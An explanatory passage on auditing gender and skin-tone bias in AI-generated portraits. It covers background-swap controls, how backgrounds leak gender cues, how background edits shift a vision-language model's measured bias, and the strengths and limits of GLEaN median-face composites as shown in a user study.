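To test how the setting affects the score, the auditor can keep each doctor unchanged and replace the background with plain grey, a hospital ward and a kitchen in turn. If the average calibrated score rises by 0.12 when a kitchen replaces the ward, the setting caused the increase, because the people are the same. Cutting out and pasting a person can also affect the score, since even nearly invisible changes can move a picture in CLIP space. As a control, the auditor should also paste each person back onto the original background.

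Backgrounds in real photographs also contain information about gender. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out the people in four collections, a classifier still guessed their gender correctly 58 to 66% of the time. They recommend publishing every bias score with the percentage by which it changes after such edits. That percentage is unstable when the original score is close to zero, so the change on the calibrated scale is more useful for portraits.

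Models that answer questions about pictures can also be sensitive to backgrounds. Slightly blurring the backgrounds in one image collection changed the measured bias of one such model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 166%. The questions were about personality, skills and suitable jobs, so this result doesn't show that the model would mislabel gender.

Showing people the faces requires no classifier labels, but 200 separate portraits take time to view. GLEaN combines the portraits for each prompt into one by aligning the faces and taking the median colour at every pixel. Ding and colleagues tested these composites with 291 people in the United States. One group saw composites for 40 prompts, and the other saw a table of average skin tones and gender shares based on CLIP's labels. The composite group spent an average of 56.3 seconds viewing them, compared with 82.7 seconds for the table group. The groups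 did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the patterns, and both noticed substantial gender and skin-tone biases.

A composite can show which gender is more common, but not by how much. If a pixel is dark in the men's portraits and light in the women's, the median is dark whether men make up 55% or 95% of the set. The alignment step also discards faces that the software can't detect or that are turned too far to one side, which could remove one gender more often. An auditor who publishes a composite of the doctors should print the human count of women and men and the number of discarded portraits beside it.
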